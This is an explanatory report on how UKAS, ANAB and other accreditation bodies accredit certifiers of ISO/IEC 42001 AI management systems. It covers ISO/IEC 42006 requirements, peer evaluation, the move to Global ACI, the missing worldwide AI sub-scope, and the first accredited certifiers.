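# UKAS accreditation of AI management system certifiers and its recognition abroad

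## Accreditation and its recognition between countries

The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) is the UK's national accreditation body. It assesses whether laboratories, inspection bodies and certification bodies are competent and impartial, and accredits those that pass. They include firms that certify AI management systems, which are the policies, roles, risk processes and reviews an organisation uses to govern its AI. ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in 2023, sets the requirements for these systems.

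A British firm may audit a company in Singapore whose customers are in Germany, and those customers have to decide how much to rely on the certificate. That depends partly on agreements among accreditation bodies, and partly on local law and what buyers require.

### The chain of checks

An organisation that provides or uses AI is at the bottom of the chain. ISO/IEC 42001 requires it to establish, maintain and keep improving a management system. According to the official abstract in Standards.ie's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), the standard applies to organisations of any size or type.

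The organisation can then hire a certification body (a "certifier") to audit the system and issue a certificate. Certifiers of all kinds of management system, from quality to food safety, follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers areas including legal responsibility, conflicts of interest and the competence of auditors. Since July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has supplemented it for AI.

An accreditation body then assesses the certifier, and must itself meet a third standard, ISO/IEC 17011. Part of the assessment is a document review. India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB) uses a form for this, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), which lists the requirements clause by clause. The certifier enters where its own manuals address each requirement, and the assessors mark yes or no and comment. Assessors also attend audits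 to watch the certifier's staff at work.

Accreditation bodies undergo peer evaluation by experts from their counterparts in other countries, rather than being accredited themselves. Every four years, a team of more than ten evaluators reviews UKAS's policies, procedures and services and spends at least a week on site. UKAS reports that its latest evaluation ended successfully in November 2024. European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), the association of European accreditation bodies to which UKAS belongs, oversees the process. EA had scheduled 21 peer evaluations for 2026 and completed 12 by the end of June (EA, 2026). The worldwide body above EA evaluates it in turn, and planned to do so again in the second half of 2026.

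The evaluators at the top of this chain come from organisations that will also be evaluated. They know the work better than outsiders do, but have some reason to be lenient with colleagues.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certifiers from offering management system consultancy, and ISO/IEC 42006 widens the ban. As the side-by-side text from NABCB shows, a certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. Serving as a client's external data protection officer counts as such advice. The certifier also may not carry out the client's internal audits, even if they are called "inspections" or "assessments". It may point out room for improvement it notices during an audit, provided it does not recommend a specific solution.

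The requirements for people are more detailed. Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of experience related to AI systems, and 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems. Auditors must also have completed ten audit days or three management system audits within the past five years. Some knowledge can be spread across the team, including knowledge of machine learning methods, bias, data quality and impact assessment. The team must also know the legal obligations that apply to AI.

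A team leader should have gained experience under someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Until the end of 2027, two years after the year of publication, three audits against ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, are accepted instead. Some such concession was probably unavoidable, since few auditors can have completed three AI audits by 2025. But this means that, for now, someone who has audited only information security can lead an AI audit.

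A certifier also may not outsource the certification work to another organisation, and it must hold insurance or an equivalent in proportion to the turnover of the clients it audits. This cover is for failures in certification, not for product liability arising from the clients' AI.

Before the audit, the certifier must ask the client whether any information is too confidential to show auditors. The standard's examples include source code and raw data. The certifier then decides whether it can audit the system adequately without that material, and if it cannot, the audit does not go ahead until the client grants access. A client may therefore obtain a certificate without any auditor having looked at its code or data.

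An AI management system certificate covers how an organisation manages its AI. An auditor may check that a company assesses the risks of its chatbot, has put someone in charge of it and reviews how it performs. The auditor does not test the chatbot, and a certified company can still release an unsafe model. ISO/IEC 42006 therefore requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The certificate must also identify the version of the organisation's "statement of applicability", which records which of the controls in ISO/IEC 42001 it applies.

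In November 2025, EA adopted a resolution that requires its members to use the new standard, ISO/IEC 42006, when they accredit certifiers of AI management systems (EA, 2025). UKAS and its European counterparts therefore have to use the same standard.

### From IAF and ILAC to Global ACI

Until the end of 2025, two organisations managed recognition at the global level, each through an arrangement in which accreditation bodies accept one another's accreditations as equivalent. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) called its arrangement the MRA, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) called its own the MLA.

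ILAC and IAF divided the field by activity, as a list of endorsed standards from the Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation, APAC (2025), shows. ILAC dealt with testing, calibration and medical laboratories, inspection bodies, and a few specialised services such as biobanking. IAF dealt with bodies that certify management systems, products or persons, and with those that verify claims such as a company's greenhouse gas emissions. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, so only the IAF side applies to it directly. The ILAC side would apply if a laboratory tested an AI system itself under the laboratory standard ISO/IEC 17025, but that is a separate service that leads to a test report.

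IAF and ILAC agreed in 2019 to form a single organisation, and Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) took over their work on 1 January 2026. Global ACI brings together accreditation bodies and stakeholders from 142 countries, according to UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI*, and runs a single mutual recognition arrangement (MRA). EA lists the arrangement's eleven general scopes, which include certification of management systems.

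Little changed for firms that already held an accreditation. Brahim Houla, who chairs Global ACI, wrote to regulators in April 2026 that recognition of existing accredited results would continue without interruption. His letter, available as NATA's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), reports that most members of the predecessor bodies had moved to Global ACI by then. Lithuania's entry for management system certification in Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Multilateral Recognition Arrangement Signatories* (2026) is still dated 12 July 2019, more than six years before Global ACI began work.

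Accredited certifiers with a licence may print the IAF mark on their certificates to show that the accreditation falls under the worldwide arrangement. Global ACI has designed a replacement and planned to introduce it country by country as registration went through. In April 2026 its members decided that this would confuse the market and might put some certifiers at a disadvantage, so they paused the launch and left the matter for a committee meeting in October, as UKAS's *Technical Bulletin* (2026) explains. Existing licence holders can keep using the old marks, which Global ACI expects to retire on 1 January 2029, or later if necessary.

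New certifiers are worse off because UKAS stopped taking applications for the IAF mark on 1 January 2026, and those without a licence must wait for the new mark. An established firm that adds AI to its services may already have a licence, but a specialist AI auditor first accredited in 2026 would have had no worldwide mark to show its clients.

### Main scope and sub-scope

The arrangement that Global ACI inherited from IAF has five levels, and a signatory's recognition does not automatically cover all of them. The information security standard, ISO/IEC 27001, is a good example because it has been in the arrangement for years and resembles ISO/IEC 42001 in form.

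| Level | Content | Information security | AI management |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rules for the accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011 | ISO/IEC 17011 |
| 2 | Type of activity | Management system certification | Management system certification |
| 3 | General rules for the certifier | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
| 4 | Rules for the certifier in this field | ISO/IEC 27006 | ISO/IEC 42006 (not in IAF's scope) |
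| 5 | Standard the client must meet | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001 (not in IAF's scope) |

Levels 2 and 3 together make up a main scope, and levels 4 and 5 make up a sub-scope within it. Recognition at main scope means that certificates are "equally reliable", while recognition at sub-scope means that they are "equivalent" (IAF, 2025).

The first promise covers the certifier. If two accreditation bodies have both signed for management system certification, each accepts that the other's certifiers follow the same general rules on impartiality, competence and audit procedure. The second promise also covers the certificate. Both bodies' certifiers audit against the same standard, under the same rules for that field, so an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate from one should be acceptable in place of a certificate from the other.

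An accreditation body can be recognised for the main scope long before it is recognised for a particular sub-scope. According to IAF's membership list of July 2025, Belgium's accreditation body joined the main scope in September 1999 and the ISO/IEC 27001 sub-scope in February 2025. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States joined the main scope in January 1998 and the same sub-scope in April 2018. Brazil's accreditation body had also signed for the main scope, but its only management system sub-scopes were quality and environmental management.

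### The place of ISO/IEC 42001

IAF's *Annex 1*, which gives the scope of the arrangement at the end of 2024, includes ISO/IEC 27001 but not ISO/IEC 42001. IAF closed without adding it. The last scope table on IAF's website contains later additions, such as a standard for the carbon footprint of products, but still has no entry for AI. The last new management system standards were for anti-bribery and compliance, which members agreed on in December 2024 (IAF, 2025).

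Timing may partly explain this, since ISO/IEC 42006, the natural candidate for level 4, came out less than six months before IAF ceased operations. But timing cannot be the whole explanation, because IAF had admitted the medical device standard ISO 13485 with nothing at level 4.

Global ACI does not appear to have filled the gap in its first months. On 23 April 2026 it recognised EA for two new sub-scopes, a food wholesale standard and product carbon footprints, neither of which concerns AI. Global ACI may have opened an AI sub-scope for which EA had not yet applied, but in June 2026 the European bodies, including UKAS, had no worldwide recognition for ISO/IEC 42001 through EA.

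The Asia-Pacific region acted earlier. APAC's September 2025 list puts ISO/IEC 42006 at level 4 and ISO/IEC 42001 at level 5, and APAC (2026) lists AI management systems among the scopes of its regional arrangement. This helps APAC's members, including ANAB, but does not help UKAS, whose region is Europe.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from a UKAS-accredited certifier has worldwide backing only at the main scope level. Other signatories accept that the certifier runs its audits as reliably as the certifiers they accredit themselves. They have made no worldwide commitment on the AI-specific requirements, such as whether its auditors know enough about machine learning. The accreditation is still genuine, because UKAS can assess a certifier against ISO/IEC 42006 whether or not a sub-scope exists.

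IAF's procedures would be a precedent if Global ACI adds a sub-scope for AI management systems. IAF's members voted on new sub-scopes by letter ballot, as they did for compliance management (IAF, 2025). A 2016 resolution, IAF's *General Policy for MLA Scope Extensions under Management System Certification* (2016), lets a signatory for the main scope, ISO/IEC 17021-1, join any new management system sub-scope by declaring that it has introduced the sub-scope and meets the relevant requirements. Only a signatory that lacks the main scope needs a full evaluation. A regional group that already has the main scope needs a document review and at least one member that has signed.

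Accreditation bodies can join a new sub-scope quickly. IAF's *GA Resolutions* lists 24, including UKAS and ANAB, that joined the anti-bribery sub-scope within a year of the vote. ANAB joined in May 2025, about five months after the vote. Only three joined the compliance management sub-scope, which was introduced at the same time, so speed depends on whether accreditation bodies see demand.

Global ACI may write new rules, but IAF ML 4, the policy document on which the 2016 resolution rests, was not among those IAF withdrew when it closed, and it remains valid until further notice. If the rule holds for AI, a new sub-scope would give certificates the formal status of "equivalent" almost at once. Peer evaluators would not check how each accreditation body accredits AI certifiers until their next visit, so the new status alone would give buyers little reason to trust the certificates more.

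### Accredited once, accepted everywhere?

On the signature sheet of the Global ACI mutual recognition arrangement, an accreditation body and the chair of a Global ACI committee agree to abide by the terms "to the best of our ability". Buyers do not sign it, nor do regulators in their capacity as regulators. The arrangement is therefore more modest than the slogan people in the field like to use for mutual recognition, "accredited once, accepted everywhere". APAC (2021) likewise describes its regional arrangement as a set of obligations on its full members, which are accreditation bodies.

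Regulators can choose whether to rely on the Global ACI arrangement. Houla's letter offers them a model clause for laws, tenders and scheme rules, requiring certificates to come from bodies accredited by a signatory to the arrangement "for the relevant standard and scope". Until a government or purchaser adopts such wording, a certificate holder cannot enforce the arrangement against them.

The closing words of the clause are ambiguous when applied to AI. On a loose reading, an accreditation body satisfies them if it is a signatory for management system certification in general. On a strict reading, it needs recognition for ISO/IEC 42001 itself, which UKAS could not have shown through EA in mid-2026. Anyone who copies the clause into a tender for AI services would be wise to state which reading applies.

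Some regulators, by contrast, accept only their own accreditation bodies. The EU's carbon border levy, in force since January 2026, requires importers to have the emissions embedded in certain goods verified. According to EA's report on the first half of the year, the verifier must be accredited by a national body in the EU or the wider European Economic Area, and a verifier based elsewhere has to apply to one of these. Accreditation from a body outside that area does not count for this purpose, whatever arrangements that body has signed.

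In voluntary markets, customers decide which accreditations to accept. Many will accept any accreditation under the arrangement, but some want one from a body they know, and certifiers plan for this. The British firm BSI, for example, announced in March 2026 that it held three separate accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001 (BSI, 2026). The expense of the second and third would be hard to justify if one were accepted everywhere.

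Even if their accreditations were fully equivalent, two certificates would not be interchangeable in every respect, because each covers particular activities and sites and is based on its own statement of applicability. One company's certificate may cover all of its AI development and another's only a single customer service tool, even though every signatory accepts both accreditations.

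## The United Kingdom: how UKAS accredits AI certifiers

UKAS is a not-for-profit company that the government created in 1995 by merging several public and private accreditation services. The Accreditation Regulations 2009 appoint it as the UK's sole national accreditation body. UKAS began work on AI management systems soon after ISO/IEC 42001 came out, and accredited its first AI certifier in late 2025.

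### Legal position

A 2008 EU regulation requires a single national accreditation body and treats accreditation as a public authority activity. Great Britain kept an amended version after Brexit, and the EU version still applies in Northern Ireland. UKAS is the national body under both.

The Department for Business and Trade's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023) describes how the government and UKAS work together. It is not legally binding, and either side can end it with 12 months' notice. Ministers set annual priorities for UKAS, and officials meet its managers every quarter. UKAS gets most of its money from fees it charges the bodies it assesses, though the government will consider requests for help with new services that support government policies.

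UKAS may accredit only the activities on a list attached to the memorandum. The list includes management system certification under ISO/IEC 17021-1, but the individual management system standards are listed on UKAS's website instead. UKAS could therefore add AI without a change to the memorandum. Where a standard has its own entry on the list, UKAS can accredit against it only while that entry remains. In July 2026 the Department for Business and Trade removed the entry for an imaging services standard because a licence agreement had ended, and UKAS can no longer accredit against it, according to the *MoU between DBT and UKAS* (2023).

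Under the memorandum, the government recognises only UKAS's accreditation of UK certifiers, in both "the voluntary and mandatory sectors". Since January 2023, however, government policy has also treated as equivalent the services of foreign accreditation bodies that have signed the EA, ILAC or IAF arrangements (summarised in UKAS's *UK accreditation post EU-exit*).

These rules are compatible because they apply to different certifiers. A firm established in the UK must use UKAS, even if another accreditation body would be more lenient. A firm established elsewhere can use its own country's body. If an American certifier accredited by ANAB sells ISO/IEC 42001 certificates to British customers, government policy is to treat its accreditation as equivalent to one from UKAS. In the memorandum, the government likewise promises to encourage recognition of foreign accreditations "where appropriate",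 but only for certifiers established outside the UK.

The memorandum requires UK certifiers to use UKAS when they want accreditation "for the UK market". A British group can still seek accreditation abroad for its foreign business, as BSI has done in the Netherlands.

Equivalence matters less where the law requires accredited testing or certification, because the government has committed to specifying UKAS-accredited bodies in those cases. ISO/IEC 42001 certification is voluntary, so British customers can accept a certificate from a certifier accredited abroad.

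### The pilot

ISO/IEC 42001 was published on 18 December 2023. UKAS then invited certifiers to say by 31 March 2024 whether they wanted accreditation for it. It asked how many clients they had, where they would issue certificates, when the clients would be ready for an audit, and how many unaccredited certificates they had already issued. A certifier can audit against a new standard before any accreditation body has assessed its ability to do so, so buyers who see an early ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should check whether the certifier was accredited when it issued the certificate.

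By July 2024, six certifiers had applied for the first phase. They had to pay a development fee on top of the normal assessment fees. UKAS was writing competence criteria for its own assessors, deciding how to define the scope of an AI accreditation, and consulting other national accreditation bodies so that their approaches would match. It planned to start assessments that autumn, but warned that standards still in development, such as ISO/IEC 42006, could affect the timing.

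UKAS's *Second call for expression of interest* set a deadline of 30 June 2025 and contained much the same questions. By September, UKAS had formed a technical advisory committee to define good practice in AI certification and had hired outside specialists. Seven certifiers were close to finishing the accreditation process: Alcumus ISOQAR, BSI, Intertek, LRQA, NQA, Schellman and TUV UK. UKAS reported that another 12 were working through their applications. Schellman can apply even though it is American, because the memorandum restricts where British certifiers may apply, not which foreign firms UKAS may accredit.

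### Witnessed audits

UKAS's assessors also attend a certifier's audits of its clients to assess the audit team, because a certifier can have excellent manuals and still send out poor auditors. These are called witnessed audits or witnessed assessments.

A first certification audit normally has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors review the client's documents and decide whether the client is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff and examine records to check whether the management system works in practice. An observer can see whether the auditors follow the certifier's procedures, allow enough time, pick a sensible sample of evidence and recognise serious problems. The observer can later compare the certifier's report with what happened during the audit.

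Suppose the client uses AI to screen job applicants, and its impact assessment claims that the system treats men and women equally. A competent auditor would ask how the company tested this, on what data, and who reviewed the result. An auditor who only confirms that the document exists and is signed has not tested the claim. Assessors can also notice if the audit team starts advising the client on how to fix a problem, which ISO/IEC 42006 restricts.

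In September 2025 UKAS was conducting witnessed assessments in the UK, the United States, China and India. Its accreditation is not limited to British clients. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for BSI, which defines what BSI may certify, states that BSI has shown that it can manage certification at home "and in any other country" and that it understands local requirements. The schedule lists 15 BSI offices but marks only the one in Milton Keynes for AI management systems, so auditors abroad may work far from the office responsible for them.

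UKAS can witness only a small share of a certifier's audits, and the auditors know that an assessor is in the room. Witnessing is probably better at exposing a lack of knowledge than carelessness, because an auditor can be careful for a few days but cannot easily hide ignorance.

### The first accredited certifiers

On 17 November 2025, almost two years after ISO/IEC 42001 came out, BSI (2025) announced that it was the first certifier to gain UKAS accreditation for the standard. BSI already had accreditation for it from the Dutch accreditation body, RvA, so BMTA, a British association for measurement and testing, later wrongly reported the UKAS accreditation as "the world's first accreditation" of its kind.

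The others followed over the next year. TÜV NORD, the German group that owns TUV UK, says it received certificates for its UKAS and RvA accreditations on 30 January 2026. ISOQAR's accreditation became public in March, in Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026), and LRQA has announced its own. UKAS's schedule for NQA, dated 30 October 2026, includes AI management systems.

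At least five certifiers, all from the first group of seven, therefore had the accreditation by November 2026: BSI, ISOQAR, LRQA, NQA and TUV UK. The total may well be higher, since another 12 firms had applied. The pilot has ended, but UKAS still accepts applications, which its regular operations team now handles. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* directs readers to an online directory of the accredited firms.

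Before hiring a certifier, a customer can check its accreditation schedule. UKAS's announcement of BSI's accreditation mentioned only the general standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1. By April 2026, BSI's schedule also listed ISO/IEC 42006, so its accreditation now covers that standard's AI-specific rules.

The schedule is less informative about industries. For quality management, it divides BSI's accreditation into 38 sectors, and excludes nuclear power generation from one of them. For AI, it lists only four client roles: developer, provider, user and producer. A hospital that uses AI to read scans and a bank that uses it to approve loans would both come under "user". ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certifier to send a competent team, but the hospital cannot tell from the schedule whether BSI has auditors who know medicine.

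### Keeping a place in Europe

UKAS was a founder member of EA, whose members had to be the national accreditation bodies of countries in the EU or the European Free Trade Association, or of candidate countries. Brexit made UKAS ineligible. EA first changed its articles of association to allow a transition period until 31 January 2022, then rewrote its membership criteria so that UKAS could stay permanently.

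Since the beginning of 2022, UKAS has been a "Category B" member. BMTA's *UKAS Membership category change* lists what this status allows:

| Category B members can | Category B members cannot |
|---|---|
| Vote on most matters unrelated to the EU or its single market | Vote on matters that affect the EU, on changes to EA's articles or on its dissolution |
| Sit on the council that oversees the recognition arrangement | Chair that council |
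| Chair technical committees, such as the one for certification | Serve as president or vice-president |
| Sit on the technical management board | Sit on the executive board (EA planned to review this after five years) |

UKAS thus lost influence over how EA is run but kept some influence over its technical work. When the change was agreed, a UKAS employee chaired EA's certification committee, the committee whose work is closest to ISO/IEC 42001.

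UKAS's reduced status does not reduce the recognition of its accreditations. EA stated that UKAS's work under the European arrangement would continue to be recognised wherever the accredited firm is located. This applies to voluntary certification but not to EU product law, under which UK-based notified bodies lost their standing on 1 January 2021.

EA membership also supports UKAS's recognition outside Europe. IAF and ILAC, the predecessors of Global ACI, accepted the results of EA's peer evaluations, so UKAS could stay in the worldwide arrangements without a second full evaluation. Without EA, UKAS would have needed another route to the same status.

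The 11 European experts who carried out the November 2024 evaluation found only a few minor points to improve, according to UKAS's own summary. Even the government is promised only the executive summary of such reports, although it can ask the evaluators to look into additional matters.

The evaluation took place while UKAS was still running its AI pilot, a year before it first accredited an AI certifier. The evaluators may have looked at the plans, but they cannot have reviewed a completed AI accreditation. If EA keeps to its four-year cycle, the next full evaluation will be in about 2028. Until then, foreign buyers who rely on UKAS's AI accreditations are mostly relying on its record in other fields.

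### The government's roadmap

While UKAS was finishing its pilot, the UK government was deciding how to improve the wider market for AI assurance, which includes technical testing, bias audits and risk assessments as well as certification. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published on 3 September, puts this market at 524 companies and about £1 billion a year. It compares three ways to raise quality: certifying or registering the individuals who do the work, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the firms.

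The government chose to begin with individuals. It considered process certification and accreditation promising for the future, but judged the market "not yet mature enough" for them. AI assurance firms offer such different services that it would be hard to write one set of requirements for all of them. Few suitable standards existed, and those that did were narrow in scope.

The government's doubts were mainly about accrediting assurance firms in general, and it did not reject UKAS's programme. A firm that tests models for bias does very different work from one that audits management systems. The roadmap suggests that accredited management system certification may be the most feasible form of accreditation in the near term. It mentions the ISO/IEC 42001 pilot as an example, but adds that "the scope of existing efforts is limited".

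UKAS's account of the roadmap is more flattering to accreditation. It correctly lists the government's main commitments: to build a profession, develop a skills framework, improve access to information and set up an innovation fund. It then says UKAS plays "a vital role" in implementing the roadmap, but leaves out that the government considered accreditation as a way to raise quality and decided to postpone it. None of the commitments depends on UKAS accrediting anyone, although the government wanted organisations from the UK's quality infrastructure to join the consortium that would develop the profession.

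BCS, the professional body for IT, now chairs that consortium with government support, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). UKAS has also begun to accredit bodies that certify individuals. The roadmap had noted that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance. In August 2026, the training and certification company PECB became the first to gain UKAS accreditation for certifying people who implement or audit AI management systems, as PECB (2026) announced. Its certificates show what a person knows, but do not authorise that person's employer to issue accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

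In the memorandum, the government recommends that businesses and public authorities use UKAS-accredited certification providers where they exist, including in procurement. This general advice applies to ISO/IEC 42001, for which accredited providers have existed since November 2025.

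## The United States: ANAB and the first accredited certifiers

The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredited its first AI certifier in September 2024, almost 14 months before UKAS did. ANAB is a private body without a monopoly, so a certifier that dislikes its terms can apply to another American accreditation body.

### ANAB and its competitors

The American Society for Quality founded ANAB's predecessor in 1989, according to Industry Today's *Standards for All*. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which represents the United States at ISO, later joined as a partner. Each owned half of ANAB from 2005 until ANSI (2018) announced that it was buying the society's share. ANAB (2022) describes itself as the largest multi-disciplinary accreditation body in North America. Like UKAS, it has to support itself, so it needs business from the certifiers it assesses.

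British law requires a single national accreditation body, whereas the United States leaves accreditation to the private sector. IAF's 2025 resolutions list three American signatories that certifiers of management systems can use: ANAB, the International Accreditation Service (IAS) and the United Accreditation Foundation (UAF). IAS listed ISO/IEC 42001 as a new programme in November 2025, which gave AI certifiers at least one American alternative to ANAB (IAS, 2025).

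Federal agencies decide which accreditation bodies to accept for each of their programmes. For example, the Food and Drug Administration has recognised ANAB under a food safety law, according to a notice in ANAB's *Heads Up for Management Systems*.

### Choosing one's own assessor

Competition gives accreditation bodies a reason to be quick and cheap. ENERGY STAR, the energy efficiency label, provides some evidence that such competition can work. By March 2011 the Environmental Protection Agency had recognised 24 accreditation bodies, 19 certifiers and more than 200 laboratories for the label. An IAF case study (2021) reports that the market soon offered competitive services and rates. Of the nearly 1,800 product models the programme tested in 2018, 97% complied.

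IAF was hardly a neutral judge of accreditation, and the figures do not show that competition caused the high compliance. Someone can also check an ENERGY STAR certification by taking a refrigerator off the shelf and measuring its electricity use, which would expose a lax certifier. There is no comparable test of whether a company governs its AI well.

The worry is that certifiers will choose the most lenient assessor. Veterans Education Success' *Title IV Accreditation Regulatory Capture and Competition* (2026) makes this argument about American colleges, which need accreditation for their students to receive federal aid. The advocacy group expects colleges to pick the most lenient accreditor because none has much more prestige than the others, and it expects accreditors to lower their standards to attract colleges.

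Competition among certifiers, one level down, raises a similar concern. According to the law article *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (2014), it sometimes leads them to lower their standards to cut costs and demand less of clients. Before federal rules for organic food took effect in 2002, some organic certifiers competed by being stricter than the rest. The Scholars Strategy Network recounts that many observers then feared a race to the bottom, because clients could shop for lax inspection under a uniform standard.

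AI accreditation resembles these cases only in part. ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, and a customer who knows ANAB's name may value its accreditation above a competitor's. But the worldwide arrangement treats its signatories as equals, which weakens the reward for being strict. Peer evaluation should keep them all above a minimum standard but gives them little reason to do more than that.

So far there is little sign that AI certifiers are seeking out lenient assessors. BSI and the German firm DQS both went to ANAB in early 2026 rather than to a smaller American body such as IAS. That suggests reputation matters, but IAS had only just added AI to its services, so the two firms may have had little choice.

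### The ISO/IEC 42001 programme

ANAB launched its programme in January 2024, a month after ISO/IEC 42001 came out. In August, Brenda Bissell, a senior accreditation manager, reported in ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* that 15 certifiers had applied and a few were close to finishing.

ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists the current requirements. Certifiers must meet ANAB's general requirements for management system certification, as well as ISO/IEC 42006 and Accreditation Rule 59. ANAB issues numbered rules to supplement the international standards. Rule 45, for instance, covers medical device certification, and Rule 18 covers the scheduling of witnessed audits. ANAB's programme page lists Rule 59 without describing it. These rules bind only the certifiers ANAB accredits, so they are one way its requirements could differ from UKAS's even though both use ISO/IEC 42006.

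### Schellman's eight months

Schellman, an audit firm based in Tampa, began the accreditation process in February 2024. ANAB's assessors watched it audit Evisort, which sells AI software for managing contracts. Over several rounds, they gave feedback and Schellman adjusted its approach. They did the same during Schellman's audit of StackAware, which advises on AI risk, and then visited Schellman's office to examine its policies and procedures. On 24 September Schellman (2024) announced that it was the first certifier to gain ANAB's accreditation for the standard.

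ANAB and Schellman disagreed about how much auditors should see. Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog* reports that the process at first required companies to make their algorithms transparent. Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai, objected that few clients would agree because their algorithms are often trade secrets. ANAB eventually accepted the objection, which left open how an auditor can judge whether a company has dealt with bias and hallucinations if the company will not reveal how its system works.

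It is uncomfortable that a firm under assessment persuaded its assessor to drop a requirement, particularly when the assessor has competitors. But this was the first assessment of its kind for ANAB too, and the original demand may have been impractical. ISO/IEC 42006 later adopted a compromise on confidential material. Such influence also exists outside the American market. UKAS, which has no domestic competitor, invited certifiers in its pilot to help shape how it would apply the general standard to AI.

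By the time it was accredited, Schellman had signed 26 contracts for ISO/IEC 42001 audits. One client was a large property company whose AI estimates how much floor space a tenant needs. Desai said the company wanted a certificate to calm worries about data collection.

### Certificates issued before accreditation

A-LIGN, also of Tampa, was the next certifier to announce its accreditation, on 23 October 2024. It had issued an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to the AI video company Synthesia in September. In its press release, A-LIGN (2024) said that Synthesia and other existing customers "will now have accredited ISO 42001 certification through ANAB".

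Before a certifier is accredited, nobody independent has confirmed that it is competent and impartial, so any certificate it issues relies on its own word. The audit may still have been excellent, and the certifier may have used the same people and methods that ANAB later approved. In *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, Sartoretto (2025) reports that Jose Costa, whose firm was the first in Canada to gain accreditation for the standard, warned about cheap offers from unaccredited certifiers. The warning is sound, although Costa has a commercial interest in giving it.

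Certifiers issue some certificates before they are accredited, partly because assessors need to watch real audits. Schellman had to audit Evisort and StackAware before it could become accredited. The Synthesia audit may have served the same purpose for A-LIGN. If so, ANAB would have had good reason to stand behind it. A-LIGN did not explain in its announcement how the earlier certificates gained accredited status. A buyer who holds one should ask for a reissued certificate with ANAB's symbol, and ask whether the certifier did any further checks before reissuing it.

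More certifiers followed. DEKRA announced its ANAB accreditation on 4 November 2025 (*New Certification Provides Independent Proof of Responsible AI Governance*, 2025), and DQS (2026) announced its own on 26 February 2026. ANAB has also accredited the accounting firm Sensiba and the certifier Perry Johnson Registrars.

### Earlier than UKAS, but on what criteria?

| | ANAB | UKAS |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Programme opened in January 2024 | First call for interest closed in March 2024 |
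| Applicants in summer 2024 | 15 | 6 |
| First accreditation announced | Schellman, 24 September 2024 | BSI, 17 November 2025 |
| Status of ISO/IEC 42006 at that point | Draft | Published four months earlier |

ISO/IEC 42006 was still a draft on 17 October 2024, as Genorma's *ISO/IEC DIS 42006* shows. When ANAB accredited Schellman and A-LIGN, it therefore had the general standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42001 and any requirements it had written itself. It may also have consulted the draft, but Bissell's account of the programme that August does not mention it.

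Canada's accreditation body, the Standards Council of Canada, was more explicit about using the draft. Sartoretto explains that it deliberately used the draft to accredit its first AI certifier because its pilot had produced enough evidence to decide what competence to expect and how to witness audits. Once the final standard was published, the council began moving that certifier to it and assessed all new applicants against it.

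ANAB now requires ISO/IEC 42006, so it must have made a similar change, but it is less clear how and by when its early certifiers had to comply. In a recent transition for information security, certifiers had to adopt a revised standard by 31 March 2025. According to ANSI, ANAB asked them to submit a transition application, under rules that IAF had set for everyone. IAF seems to have left no such rules for AI. The unfinished work it passed to Global ACI included transition requirements for quality management, environmental management and the certification of persons, but none for ISO/IEC 42006.

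UKAS started later but did not entirely avoid this problem, since its announcement of BSI's accreditation cited only the general standard. For a buyer today, the date of a certificate probably matters more than which of the two bodies accredited the certifier. ANAB limits certifications to three years, so one issued in October 2024 could remain valid until October 2027, even though the original audit took place before the AI-specific rules existed.

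BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) wrongly reported a world first, since Schellman and A-LIGN had been accredited more than a year before UKAS accredited BSI. The mistake probably came from careless rewording. BSI had described itself as the first certifier in the world accredited by UKAS, which is true but easy to misread, and UKAS claimed only that BSI was first "under the UKAS process". Laszlo (2026) likewise told British businesses that UKAS's decision "now means" they could pursue accredited certification, but they could already have hired an American certifier accredited by ANAB.

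### Why firms pay for several accreditations

Each of BSI's three accreditations, from UKAS, RvA and ANAB, requires its own application and assessment. BSI says it added ANAB's to provide "the US market and beyond with confidence" in its certificates. In other words, BSI expects some American customers to trust a certificate more if an American body has accredited the certifier.

Schellman, the American firm in UKAS's first group, has gone in the opposite direction and was already seeking British accreditation when it gained ANAB's. It has not given a detailed reason, but clients whose information security certificates carry UKAS's symbol may well want the same symbol on their AI certificates. Schellman held accreditation from both ANAB and UKAS for information security before the AI standard existed (Schellman, 2023), and Desai expects clients to buy the two certifications together.

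Experience with other standards suggests that firms will keep their extra accreditations even after Global ACI creates a worldwide sub-scope for AI. Environmental management has long had its own sub-scope, so certificates under different signatories are formally equivalent. Yet Perry Johnson Registrars' *ISO 14001:2026 Transition Plan* includes, as a single routine task, obtaining accreditation for the new edition from ANAB, UKAS and the Japanese and Italian bodies, so firms evidently still find it worth paying for all four.

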